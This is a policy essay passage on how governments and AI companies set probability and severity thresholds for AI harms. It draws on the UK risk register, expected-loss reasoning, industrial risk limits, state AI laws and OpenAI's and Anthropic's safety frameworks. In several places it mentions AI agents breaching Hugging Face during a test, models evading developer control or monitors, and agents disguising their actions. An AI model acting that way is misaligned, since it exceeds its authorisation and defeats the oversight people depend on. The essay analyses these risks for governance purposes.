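The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The UK Health Security Agency also uses such scenarios, covering the next five years, in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), and stresses that they don't predict what is most likely to happen.

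Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within a set period. They use five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats change faster. According to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, the period for non-malicious risks used to be two years as well. Officials place the estimate in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, or above 25%. They also score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They put a future pandemic in the 5–25% band and rate its impact as catastrophic.

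The register therefore sets the horizon *T*, estimates *p*(*T*) and describes the severity. It doesn't set the threshold θ, since no square on the grid of likelihood and impact requires action. Officials use the grid to identify the most significant risks, and the government departments, local authorities and businesses that read the register decide how to respond.

Incidents caused by AI agents are hard to assign to one of the two periods. No human attacker intended the break-in at Hugging Face, so it could count as a cyberattack or as an accident. Suppose such an event, at national scale, had a steady 2% chance of happening in any year. As a cyberattack, it would be assessed over two years and have a chance of about 4%, which is in the third band. Reclassifying it as an accident would extend the period to five years and raise the chance to nearly 10%, which is in the fourth band, although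 the danger would be the same.

The list of risks also follows events to some extent. Defence Online (2026) reported that the new edition includes a "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. The government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain no longer depends on them. These changes look reasonable, but such an outage was possible before 2024, and the list had no separate entry for it.

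COVID-19 exposed a more serious weakness. A fixed horizon and careful bands offer little protection if officials plan for the wrong worst case. The 2017 edition treated pandemic influenza as a grave danger, but suggested that a new infectious disease other than influenza might cause up to about 100 deaths. The UK Government later replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario.

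### How the register treats AI

The UK government mostly handles AI outside this system. It distinguishes acute risks, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, from chronic ones, which weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. It classes AI as chronic, like climate change. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks and uses a different method to assess them.

The register itself treats AI mainly as something that makes acute risks worse. The guide notes that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and officials responsible for each risk must show how chronic risks affect it. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all risks under review, and pointed to the chronic assessment and the science ministry's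 separate AI risk register (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The guide to the July edition doesn't mention loss of control among the new risks.

The government published that edition on 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and two days before anybody disclosed it. The next edition will show whether officials respond by adding a scenario. Since 2025 they have been able to revise entries whenever the evidence changes, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). This lets them correct a bad estimate sooner but also makes it easier to react to the news.

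Treating AI as a chronic risk suits the accumulating damage that Kasirzadeh described but fits a sudden loss of control poorly. The public grid leaves out chronic risks, so nobody can compare loss of control with a power cut or say how likely loss of control would have to be to count as near-term.

### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks people readily accept this in aviation and medicine but forget it in public arguments about AI.

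The principle follows from comparing expected costs. Suppose a harm would cause a loss *L* and has probability *p* within the horizon, and that a safeguard costing *C* would prevent it entirely. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The safeguard is worth buying if

*p* × *L* > *C*, which means *p* > *C* / *L*.

The threshold θ is then *C* / *L*, so it falls in inverse proportion to the loss. A safeguard that costs $100 million is worth buying if a $1 billion loss is more than 10% likely, or if a $100 billion loss is more than 0.1% likely. If the safeguard removes only a fraction *r* of the risk, the threshold rises to *C* / (*r* × *L*), so the threshold for a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk is ten times as high.

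Under this rule, the threshold for a harm depends on the response being considered. A $1 million study with a one-in-ten chance of leading to prevention of a $100 billion loss is worth paying for if the loss is more than 0.01% likely. A halt to AI development would cost vastly more, so the loss would have to be much more likely to justify it. Price argues mainly about whether a danger deserves serious attention, which requires little spending, so someone can accept his conclusion and still reject an expensive measure against the same danger.

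The rule also ranks harms by priority. In an invented example, a fraud campaign has a 30% chance of causing a $1 billion loss within five years, and a cyberattack has a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss.

| Harm | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud campaign | 30% | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Cyberattack, as estimated | 0.5% | $100 billion | $500 million |
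| Cyberattack, if the estimate was ten times too high | 0.05% | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Cyberattack, if the estimate was ten times too low | 5% | $100 billion | $5 billion |

On these estimates, the cyberattack has the higher expected loss. If its estimated probability is ten times too high, its expected loss is only a sixth of the fraud's, and if the estimate is ten times too low, its expected loss is nearly 17 times the fraud's. The order reverses below a probability of 0.3%, and few people would claim to be able to tell 0.3% from 0.5% for an event that has never happened. The fraud's expected loss can't be underestimated by as much, because even a certain loss of $1 billion is only about three times the figure in the table.

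Ignoring the cyberattack because its probability is uncertain would still be a mistake. An official who thinks the three estimates are equally likely should use their average, 1.85%, which gives an expected loss of $1.85 billion. This is more than the 0.5% estimate gave, because the highest estimate raises the expected loss by many more dollars than the lowest one reduces it. But the 5% estimate accounts for nine tenths of the average, so the official needs some reason to take it seriously.

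Very low estimates deserve particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 2% chance that the calculation is badly flawed, in which case the probability is 1%. The overall probability is then about 0.02%, roughly twenty times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

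Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers claimed the risk of catastrophic failure was 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, which is close to the engineers' figure.

Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and also suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. There are so many flights that this rate still means about three accidents a year. But the comparison lacks a unit for AI equivalent to a flight. A limit of one in 10 million for each new AI model would be much looser than the same limit for all models over a century.

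Price considers Pascal's mugging, in which someone describes a loss so enormous that any probability above zero seems to justify paying to avoid it. If *L* has no limit, *C* / *L* can be as close to zero as anyone likes, which brings back the ethical futurists' threshold of almost nothing. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the surveys, but it makes the principle depend on those numbers having some value as evidence, which critics deny. A regulator can avoid the extreme case by capping *L*, for example by counting only people now alive, but this is a moral choice that Price's principle doesn't settle.

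### Limits on frequency and scale

Other industries rarely let every decision depend on a fresh calculation of costs. They set limits in advance on how often accidents of a given size may happen. Engineers draw these limits on an F-N diagram, which has the number of deaths, *N*, along the bottom and the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents with at least that many deaths up the side. Both scales rise in multiples of ten. A typical limit has the form

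*F* ≤ *k* / *N*^*a*

where *k* sets how strict the limit is and *a* sets how much stricter it becomes for larger accidents. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years. With *a* = 1, it tolerates 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, which treats a hundred times the deaths as a hundred times as bad. With *a* = 2, it tolerates such an accident only once in 10 million years. A regulator might choose the second line because a very large disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy public trust or leave nobody able to help. The simple expected-loss rule leaves out this extra aversion to large disasters unless someone adds it to *L*.

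Many industries set two thresholds for risk. Risks above the upper threshold are unacceptable, and risks below the lower one need no further work. Operators must keep reducing risks that fall between the two until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected examples from several industries.

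| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
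| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Some of that gap must reflect what each regulator was willing to tolerate and how widely each limit applied, because engineering can't explain a difference that large. Numbers make a threshold explicit and steady, but somebody still has to choose them. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits.

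Experts' estimates of AI risk are far above even the loosest of these limits. The Delphi study's reference level of 10% over five years, which most of its 24 risks exceeded, is about 2% a year. That is around 200 times the frequency at which British regulators call a transport accident with 1,000 deaths unacceptable. The comparison is rough, because Saeri and colleagues also counted purely financial losses as catastrophes. If the experts' estimates are even roughly right, AI would fail the tests that other dangerous industries have to pass, but nobody has checked those estimates the way engineers check a valve's failure rate.

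### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed adapting such limits to the most advanced AI systems. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a company might promise that releasing a model will not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

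A company or regulator would first decide which harms count, over what period and where, and whether to include indirect effects such as lost jobs. It would then set an acceptable level of risk by weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how cautious to be under uncertainty. A twelve-month period would suit companies' yearly planning but leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

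The total risk allowed also depends on how many categories have their own limit. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, which were flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. If an official divides AI risk into 24 categories and applies the limit meant for the total to each one, the total risk allowed could be up to 24 times what was intended.

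The best argument for a risk threshold is that a company states it before seeing the estimate. Once it has seen the estimate, it has every incentive to call the risk acceptable. Setting the threshold first would also work against panic, because an official who had set a 5% limit in June would have to say in August whether the probability had risen or the limit had come down. But a company that can't change the limit may be tempted to produce a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors judge separate steps, so that none of them controls the total.

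They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable for companies to use risk thresholds alone. A model's abilities are easier to test than the chance that somebody will use them to kill people.

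Companies have followed the second half of this advice much more than the first. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reported that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance. It proposed that developers eventually express one as probability multiplied by severity, and until then assign probabilities to described scenarios. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a useful test, which is whether different evaluators with the same resources would agree that a model has crossed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance.

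*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes another way a limit can weaken. Many companies measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. Some compare a new model with their own previous one, and others with a competitor's. Suppose each model may add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Twenty models could each pass while the total rose by two percentage points. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. A limit on the total risk would prevent this increase, but nobody has established who would be responsible for a total that several companies contribute to.

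*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, reported that thresholds were still largely qualitative by September 2026. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identify a danger but don't specify how much uplift is too much. The paper compares two ways to produce numbers. One breaks an attack into steps, estimates each, and runs thousands of simulations to get a range for the yearly damage. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which new evidence about one part updates the probabilities of the rest. Both need much more testing before a regulator could use them.

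### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Two American states have set numerical thresholds for severity. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which uses the term "critical harm", in June 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, requiring large AI developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk".

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
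|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Financial damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Likelihood | A "foreseeable and material" risk | An "unreasonable risk" |
| Period | None stated | None stated |

New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The 2026 amendments borrowed heavily from SB 53 and appear to lower New York's figure to more than 50 people as well. The act takes effect in January 2027.

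Jackson and colleagues give California's figure as more than 50 deaths, but the law also counts serious injuries, so an incident that killed nobody could qualify. The law covers only certain causes, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face resembles the last two, but nobody has reported damage near the required scale. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes hiring software that treats thousands of people unfairly in separate decisions.

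Both laws define how bad a harm must be, but not how likely or how soon. A developer who considers a 0.1% chance of 50 deaths immaterial and one who acts on a 0.001% chance can both comply. For industrial sites, British safety regulators' guidance has since 2001 treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. A legislature could add a similar frequency limit to a law like SB 53, but it would then need estimates that a court could trust.

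### Whether the probabilities are good enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who studied election deepfakes, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate the probability. Insurers estimate risk from past cases, but there are no past cases of AI causing an existential catastrophe. Astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The remaining method is expert judgement, but one expert's guess can be a hundred times lower than another's, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw little reason for a government to act on the higher one.

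They also pointed out that a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can judge very rare events. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the error adds (*f* − *p*)² to their score on average. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only about 0.00008, while forecasting 60% when it is 50% adds 0.01, over 100 times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger tenfold and still rank among the best.

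The objection is strongest for extinction and weaker for many other harms. The American government estimated that the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage. Someone estimating the chance of another billion-dollar cyberattack can count past ones, though not reliably. Ziosi and colleagues warn that voluntary incident databases may record the most publicized events instead of the most likely or severe ones, so the availability heuristic can affect the data as well as the people who read them. Jackson and colleagues add that as attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will lose their baseline of attacks made without it and won't be able to tell how much difference AI makes.

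Price replies that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that refuses to estimate the chance of losing control of AI will still spend some amount on preventing it, and that amount implies a judgement about whether prevention is worth the money. But a government can sometimes choose a policy without settling on a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued for measures that make society more resilient, which would be useful under many different views of where AI is heading.

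A range of probabilities can be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose experts put the chance of a $100 billion loss between 0.05% and 5%. A safeguard that costs $10 million and prevents the loss is worth buying if the probability is above 0.01%, so it is justified anywhere in the range. One that costs $10 billion needs a probability above 10%, so it is not justified anywhere in the range. The experts' disagreement matters only for safeguards whose break-even probability falls within the range, and for those a better estimate would be worth paying for. Ziosi and colleagues mention a related method, robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. They note that its value for advanced AI is largely untested.

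Structured elicitation can make the estimates more comparable, though it can't make them accurate. The same panel would answer the same questions on fixed dates, regardless of the news, using the same horizon, size of harm and definitions each time. Each expert would give a reason for any change in their estimate. The Delphi study would be a good template because it already defines 24 risks over a five-year horizon. Even if the panel always estimated twice the true risk, comparing rounds would still show whether its estimate had risen. Jackson and colleagues caution that such exercises take a lot of time and money, need an experienced facilitator, and still depend on evidence from tests and real events, since experts judge poorly when they have nothing to calibrate their judgements against.

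Forecasts that resolve sooner can supply some of that evidence. A panel worried about loss of control might forecast how many companies will report within the next year that an agent escaped a test, or how often agents will disguise their actions in a standard simulation. Organisers can score these answers within months and give more weight to the people who do well. The scores will reveal a tenfold error only if the questions have close to even odds or there are enough of them.

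Experts' accuracy on such questions shows much more about how well they judge the early steps towards a disaster than the last ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament suggests that weighting experts by their scores might improve forecasts of next year's break-ins without helping to settle the dispute about extinction. The steps towards a billion-dollar cyberattack resemble past events, so scored forecasts could make a numerical threshold usable for that harm within a few years. For a permanent loss of control, experts would still have to rely on judgement for the final probability, even if they had scored well on the early steps.

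## Setting the threshold by warning signs and response time

Perhaps nobody can give a probability that others will trust for a harm such as permanent loss of control, but a government or company can still decide in advance what it will do when particular signs appear. A town on a river can agree to evacuate when the water upstream reaches a marked height without forecasting the year of its next flood, provided it knows that people can leave before the water arrives. Similar rules for AI harms need a sign to watch for and a realistic estimate of how long the response takes.

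### Capability thresholds

To set a capability threshold, a company names an ability that would make some harm possible, devises tests for it, and commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model shows that ability in the tests. The company doesn't have to predict when such a model will arrive. The method suits only harms that depend on a new ability. Hiring software can discriminate using simple, decades-old techniques, so no capability threshold would apply to it.

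OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, ties safeguards to two levels of ability. On 15 April 2025 it replaced the first version, published in December 2023. A model with "High" ability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" ability creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

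For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

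OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a level. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the results as a lower bound because users may later find ways to draw out more of the model's abilities. Experts can follow up with longer studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide, though a board committee can overrule them. The people involved can correct for a badly designed test or explain away an inconvenient result.

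### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for risks that meet five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta. In 2025 three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Some risks that don't meet the criteria become "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't set levels for.

The criteria separate two harms that people had worried about for years, AI-assisted cyberattack and political persuasion. OpenAI gave only a general reason for leaving persuasion out, so the last column is partly inference.

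| Criterion | AI-assisted cyberattack | AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: somebody can identify a causal path to severe harm | Yes, for example through attacks on industrial systems | Arguably, through manipulation on a large scale |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm | Yes, with hacking exercises | Partly; tests can show changed opinions but not changed elections |
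| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible | Hard to show |
| Net new: impossible on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if attacks no longer need skilled people | Doubtful, since propaganda was already cheap |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can put it right | Often immediate | Usually gradual, and possibly hard to reverse |

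Which harms meet the threshold depends largely on how severity is defined. OpenAI's threshold is much higher than the one in California's law on catastrophic risk, and unlike the Delphi panel's, it counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses. A stolen national election might not cause any of these on the required scale, even if it badly damaged the country.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its updated framework, explaining that many of the dangers need society-wide solutions and that it would deal with them through rules for users and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over the change. Oren Etzioni, who had once argued that superintelligence was too distant to deserve attention, told them that downgrading deception was a mistake.

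OpenAI could have cited the 2024 elections as some evidence for its decision, because researchers found no AI fake that had changed a result. Instead, it justified the decision by criteria it had introduced in the same document. The decision also meant that OpenAI no longer had to test models for persuasion before release, so convenience may have played a part, and nothing in the framework rules that out.

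In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more broadly that the framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. He saw some sense in the last criterion, since a harm that society can fix after it starts is less urgent. But he argued that persuasion might be impossible to undo, because the people affected would have been persuaded not to undo it. The same criterion would exclude Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe at nearly every stage, since each disruption is gradual and, taken alone, looks fixable.

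A risk can also be left off the list because it is hard to test. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its Research Categories partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. It also put "long-range autonomy" there, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026. Fifteen months before the attack on Hugging Face, the company had noted that a model with this ability and strong hacking skills might get past the barriers and monitors meant to contain it, but it had not set a threshold for that danger.

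In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet its legal duties in Europe and California. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI recommends addressing manipulation with system-wide safeguards and monitoring after release as well as tests beforehand. OpenAI included persuasion thirteen months after excluding it, and the obvious reason is that regulators had chosen the risks the new document covers.

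### The response-time rule

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for another threat with an unknown date. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects private data today. Mosca's inequality compares three periods:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Here *x* is how long the data must stay secret, *y* is how long switching to safer encryption will take, and *z* is how long until such a computer exists. If the inequality holds, the owner of the data should already be switching. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years, needs 10 years to switch, and expects the threat in 20. The total of 35 exceeds 20, so records it encrypts before it finishes switching may become readable while still sensitive. The secrecy period counts because a spy can copy encrypted records now and read them later.

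Mosca treated *z* as uncertain. In 2015 he put the chance of a quantum computer breaking a widely used form of encryption at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. Organisations began switching anyway, and in 2022 the American government set 2035 as its target for completing most of the work.

Mosca's rule needs two changes before it can help with AI harms. The migration time *y* becomes the **response time**, *R*, the time needed to decide on a safeguard and put it in place. The single date *z* becomes a range of possible dates, each with a probability. The secrecy period usually has no counterpart, but it does when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Nobody can recall the copies, so the company has to consider harms for as long as people might use them.

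A harm then needs action now if

*p*(*R*) ≥ θ,

where *p*(*R*) is the chance that the harm arrives before the safeguard is ready. This is the earlier test for a near-term harm with the horizon set equal to the response time. A horizon of five years no longer has to be a matter of taste, because it follows from how long the safeguard takes.

Suppose a law would take two years to pass and regulators would need three more to start enforcing it. Experts give a harm a 10% chance of arriving within four years and a 50% chance of arriving within twelve. The chance that the harm arrives before enforcement begins in year five is then at least 10%, so an official with a threshold of 10% should start work on the law now. An official who looked only at the median date of twelve years would think there were seven years to spare.

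Starting work on the law now helps only if the harm arrives in year five or later. Fitting a Weibull curve, a standard model of waiting times, to the experts' two figures gives about a 14% chance that the harm arrives within five years and 19% within six. Delaying the law by a year therefore adds around five percentage points to the chance that the harm comes first. Even without a delay, the 14% chance that the harm arrives within five years calls for a quicker safeguard.

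Response times for AI can range from minutes to years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the rules for hiring software are now due to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Companies can act much faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring for the company's training and tests. If staff receive a highest-priority alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

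A government can shorten its response time by preparing. For example, it could pass a law whose strictest powers take effect only when a named warning sign appears. This might cut *R* from five years to one, in which case the government would need a sign that appears at least a year before the harm.

Some of the warning signs in use may come too late. AI that improves itself meets OpenAI's Critical level if either an AI agent outperforms human research scientists or a full generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI itself calls the second sign a "lagging indicator", and a company that relied on it would detect the problem only after months of very fast progress. This is a practical worry because, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had once noticed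 an acceleration in its own progress only afterwards.

The rule still requires someone to estimate *p*(*R*), but only over the next few years. Forecasts over that period are easier to check, so two people who disagree completely about 2060 may be able to agree on the estimate. But the rule can make most risks urgent. With a threshold of 10% and a response time of five years, 18 of the Delphi panel's 24 risks would need immediate action. An official who can't act on all 18 at once would still have to compare expected losses to choose among them.

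### How much evidence to wait for

Starting early also means acting on weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 called this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is strong may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in AI ability could leave no time to respond. The report suggested that early-warning systems might ease the dilemma, and so might rules that require developers to show a model is safe before they release it.

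Researchers disagree about which mistake to risk. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks and how to reduce them, which they thought was still limited. They wanted more research, more openness from companies, better monitoring of harms, and a plan made in advance that matched possible findings to policy responses.

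Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release, and researchers find it easier to document harms that have happened before and are simple to measure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once called for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper concluded that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and listed 15 goals, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting staff who speak out.

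Both groups want companies to disclose more. They differ mainly over who should bear the burden while the evidence is incomplete. The events of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI staff saw some of their agents' activity on the internet about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A duty to report such events could have warned regulators in that time, which supports Casper and his colleagues. But the first accounts of the attack were wrong about what the agents were after, so legislators who wrote detailed technical rules in July might have targeted the wrong behaviour.

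A duty to report imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, so it can have a low threshold. A ban on a type of training needs stronger evidence, because it imposes a greater burden and because a mistaken ban might stop researchers from discovering the mistake.

### When competition moves a threshold

Companies that wrote down capability thresholds have often revised them. In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, no longer contained that commitment.

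*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why Anthropic turned some of its stricter requirements, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it would fall behind and safety would suffer. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also promised to produce regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals, and to match competitors' safeguards where these worked better and cost about the same.

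Competition clearly contributed to the change in this commitment, and Anthropic gave it as a reason. The company also cited slow progress by governments and the difficulty of proving whether a model is dangerous, but none of these reasons is evidence that the danger had shrunk.

The argument still has some force, because a pause by one company removes less of the risk if its rivals carry on, so it is harder to justify. But every company can say this about its rivals, and if they all do, each has a reasonable excuse and nobody pauses.

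OpenAI had already written a version of the excuse into its framework, with limits. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Because these conditions were public beforehand, outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met at least some of them.

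### When evidence moves a threshold

OpenAI has also tightened its thresholds without proof of danger. In July 2025 it treated an agent in ChatGPT as High for biology, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. That December it began planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, and it strengthened its safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company was taking the same approach as it had with biology.

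In each case the test changed from whether the model has reached this level to whether the company can show that it hasn't. This lowers θ, because weaker evidence is now enough to trigger safeguards. OpenAI can defend the change by arguing that guarding a harmless model wastes some time and money, while releasing a dangerous one could be disastrous. The company probably didn't make the change for convenience, since the safeguards slow its work, though a reputation for powerful models may also attract customers. However, tests can rarely rule anything out completely, and if every new model counts as High, the label no longer helps anyone decide which model needs the most attention.

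The biggest change began after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening as its models improved, not solely as a response to the breach.

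The incident did expose a gap. The framework deals mainly with what OpenAI must do before releasing a model, but the July agents caused harm during a test. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the most advanced training runs, and did not cover all work in which models used tools. Scott Alexander's exception for events that reveal a flaw in somebody's model of the world applies here. The new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, which is a substantial expense for a company.

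Astra exposed another gap in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which promised that if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but by August 2026 it had a model that might have reached Critical and was still using the April 2025 version. It then defined new, stricter security requirements, let some work on Astra continue under them, and kept much of the rest paused. But it wrote those requirements when it already had a valuable model, and setting thresholds in advance is meant to prevent that.

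The replacement was still unfinished on 28 September, when OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI wants such documents before it continues any advanced training run, but calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It would be hard to tailor to one company's interests if everyone used the same text. But two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in hacking ability, because one may have had much more training in it. OpenAI would also use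 other tests, which would matter more for harms such as cyberattacks.

### When nobody outside can tell

Anthropic's later revisions are harder to judge. The company lists four versions of its policy from September 2023 to May 2025. Five more followed between February and July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One of these five revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger the company had in mind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists that change and one to the threshold for automating AI research.

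Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the definitions had changed from simple statements to more specific ones. Greater detail can make a threshold easier to test, but it can also move the threshold. A reader who knows only that a model falls below the new threshold can't tell whether it would have crossed the old one.

At least one outside criticism pointed towards a better definition. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, warned that AI could speed up research considerably well before fully automating it, and said that Anthropic's argument missed this. By November, Anthropic was using a threshold based directly on acceleration. A model meets it if AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI abilities improve.

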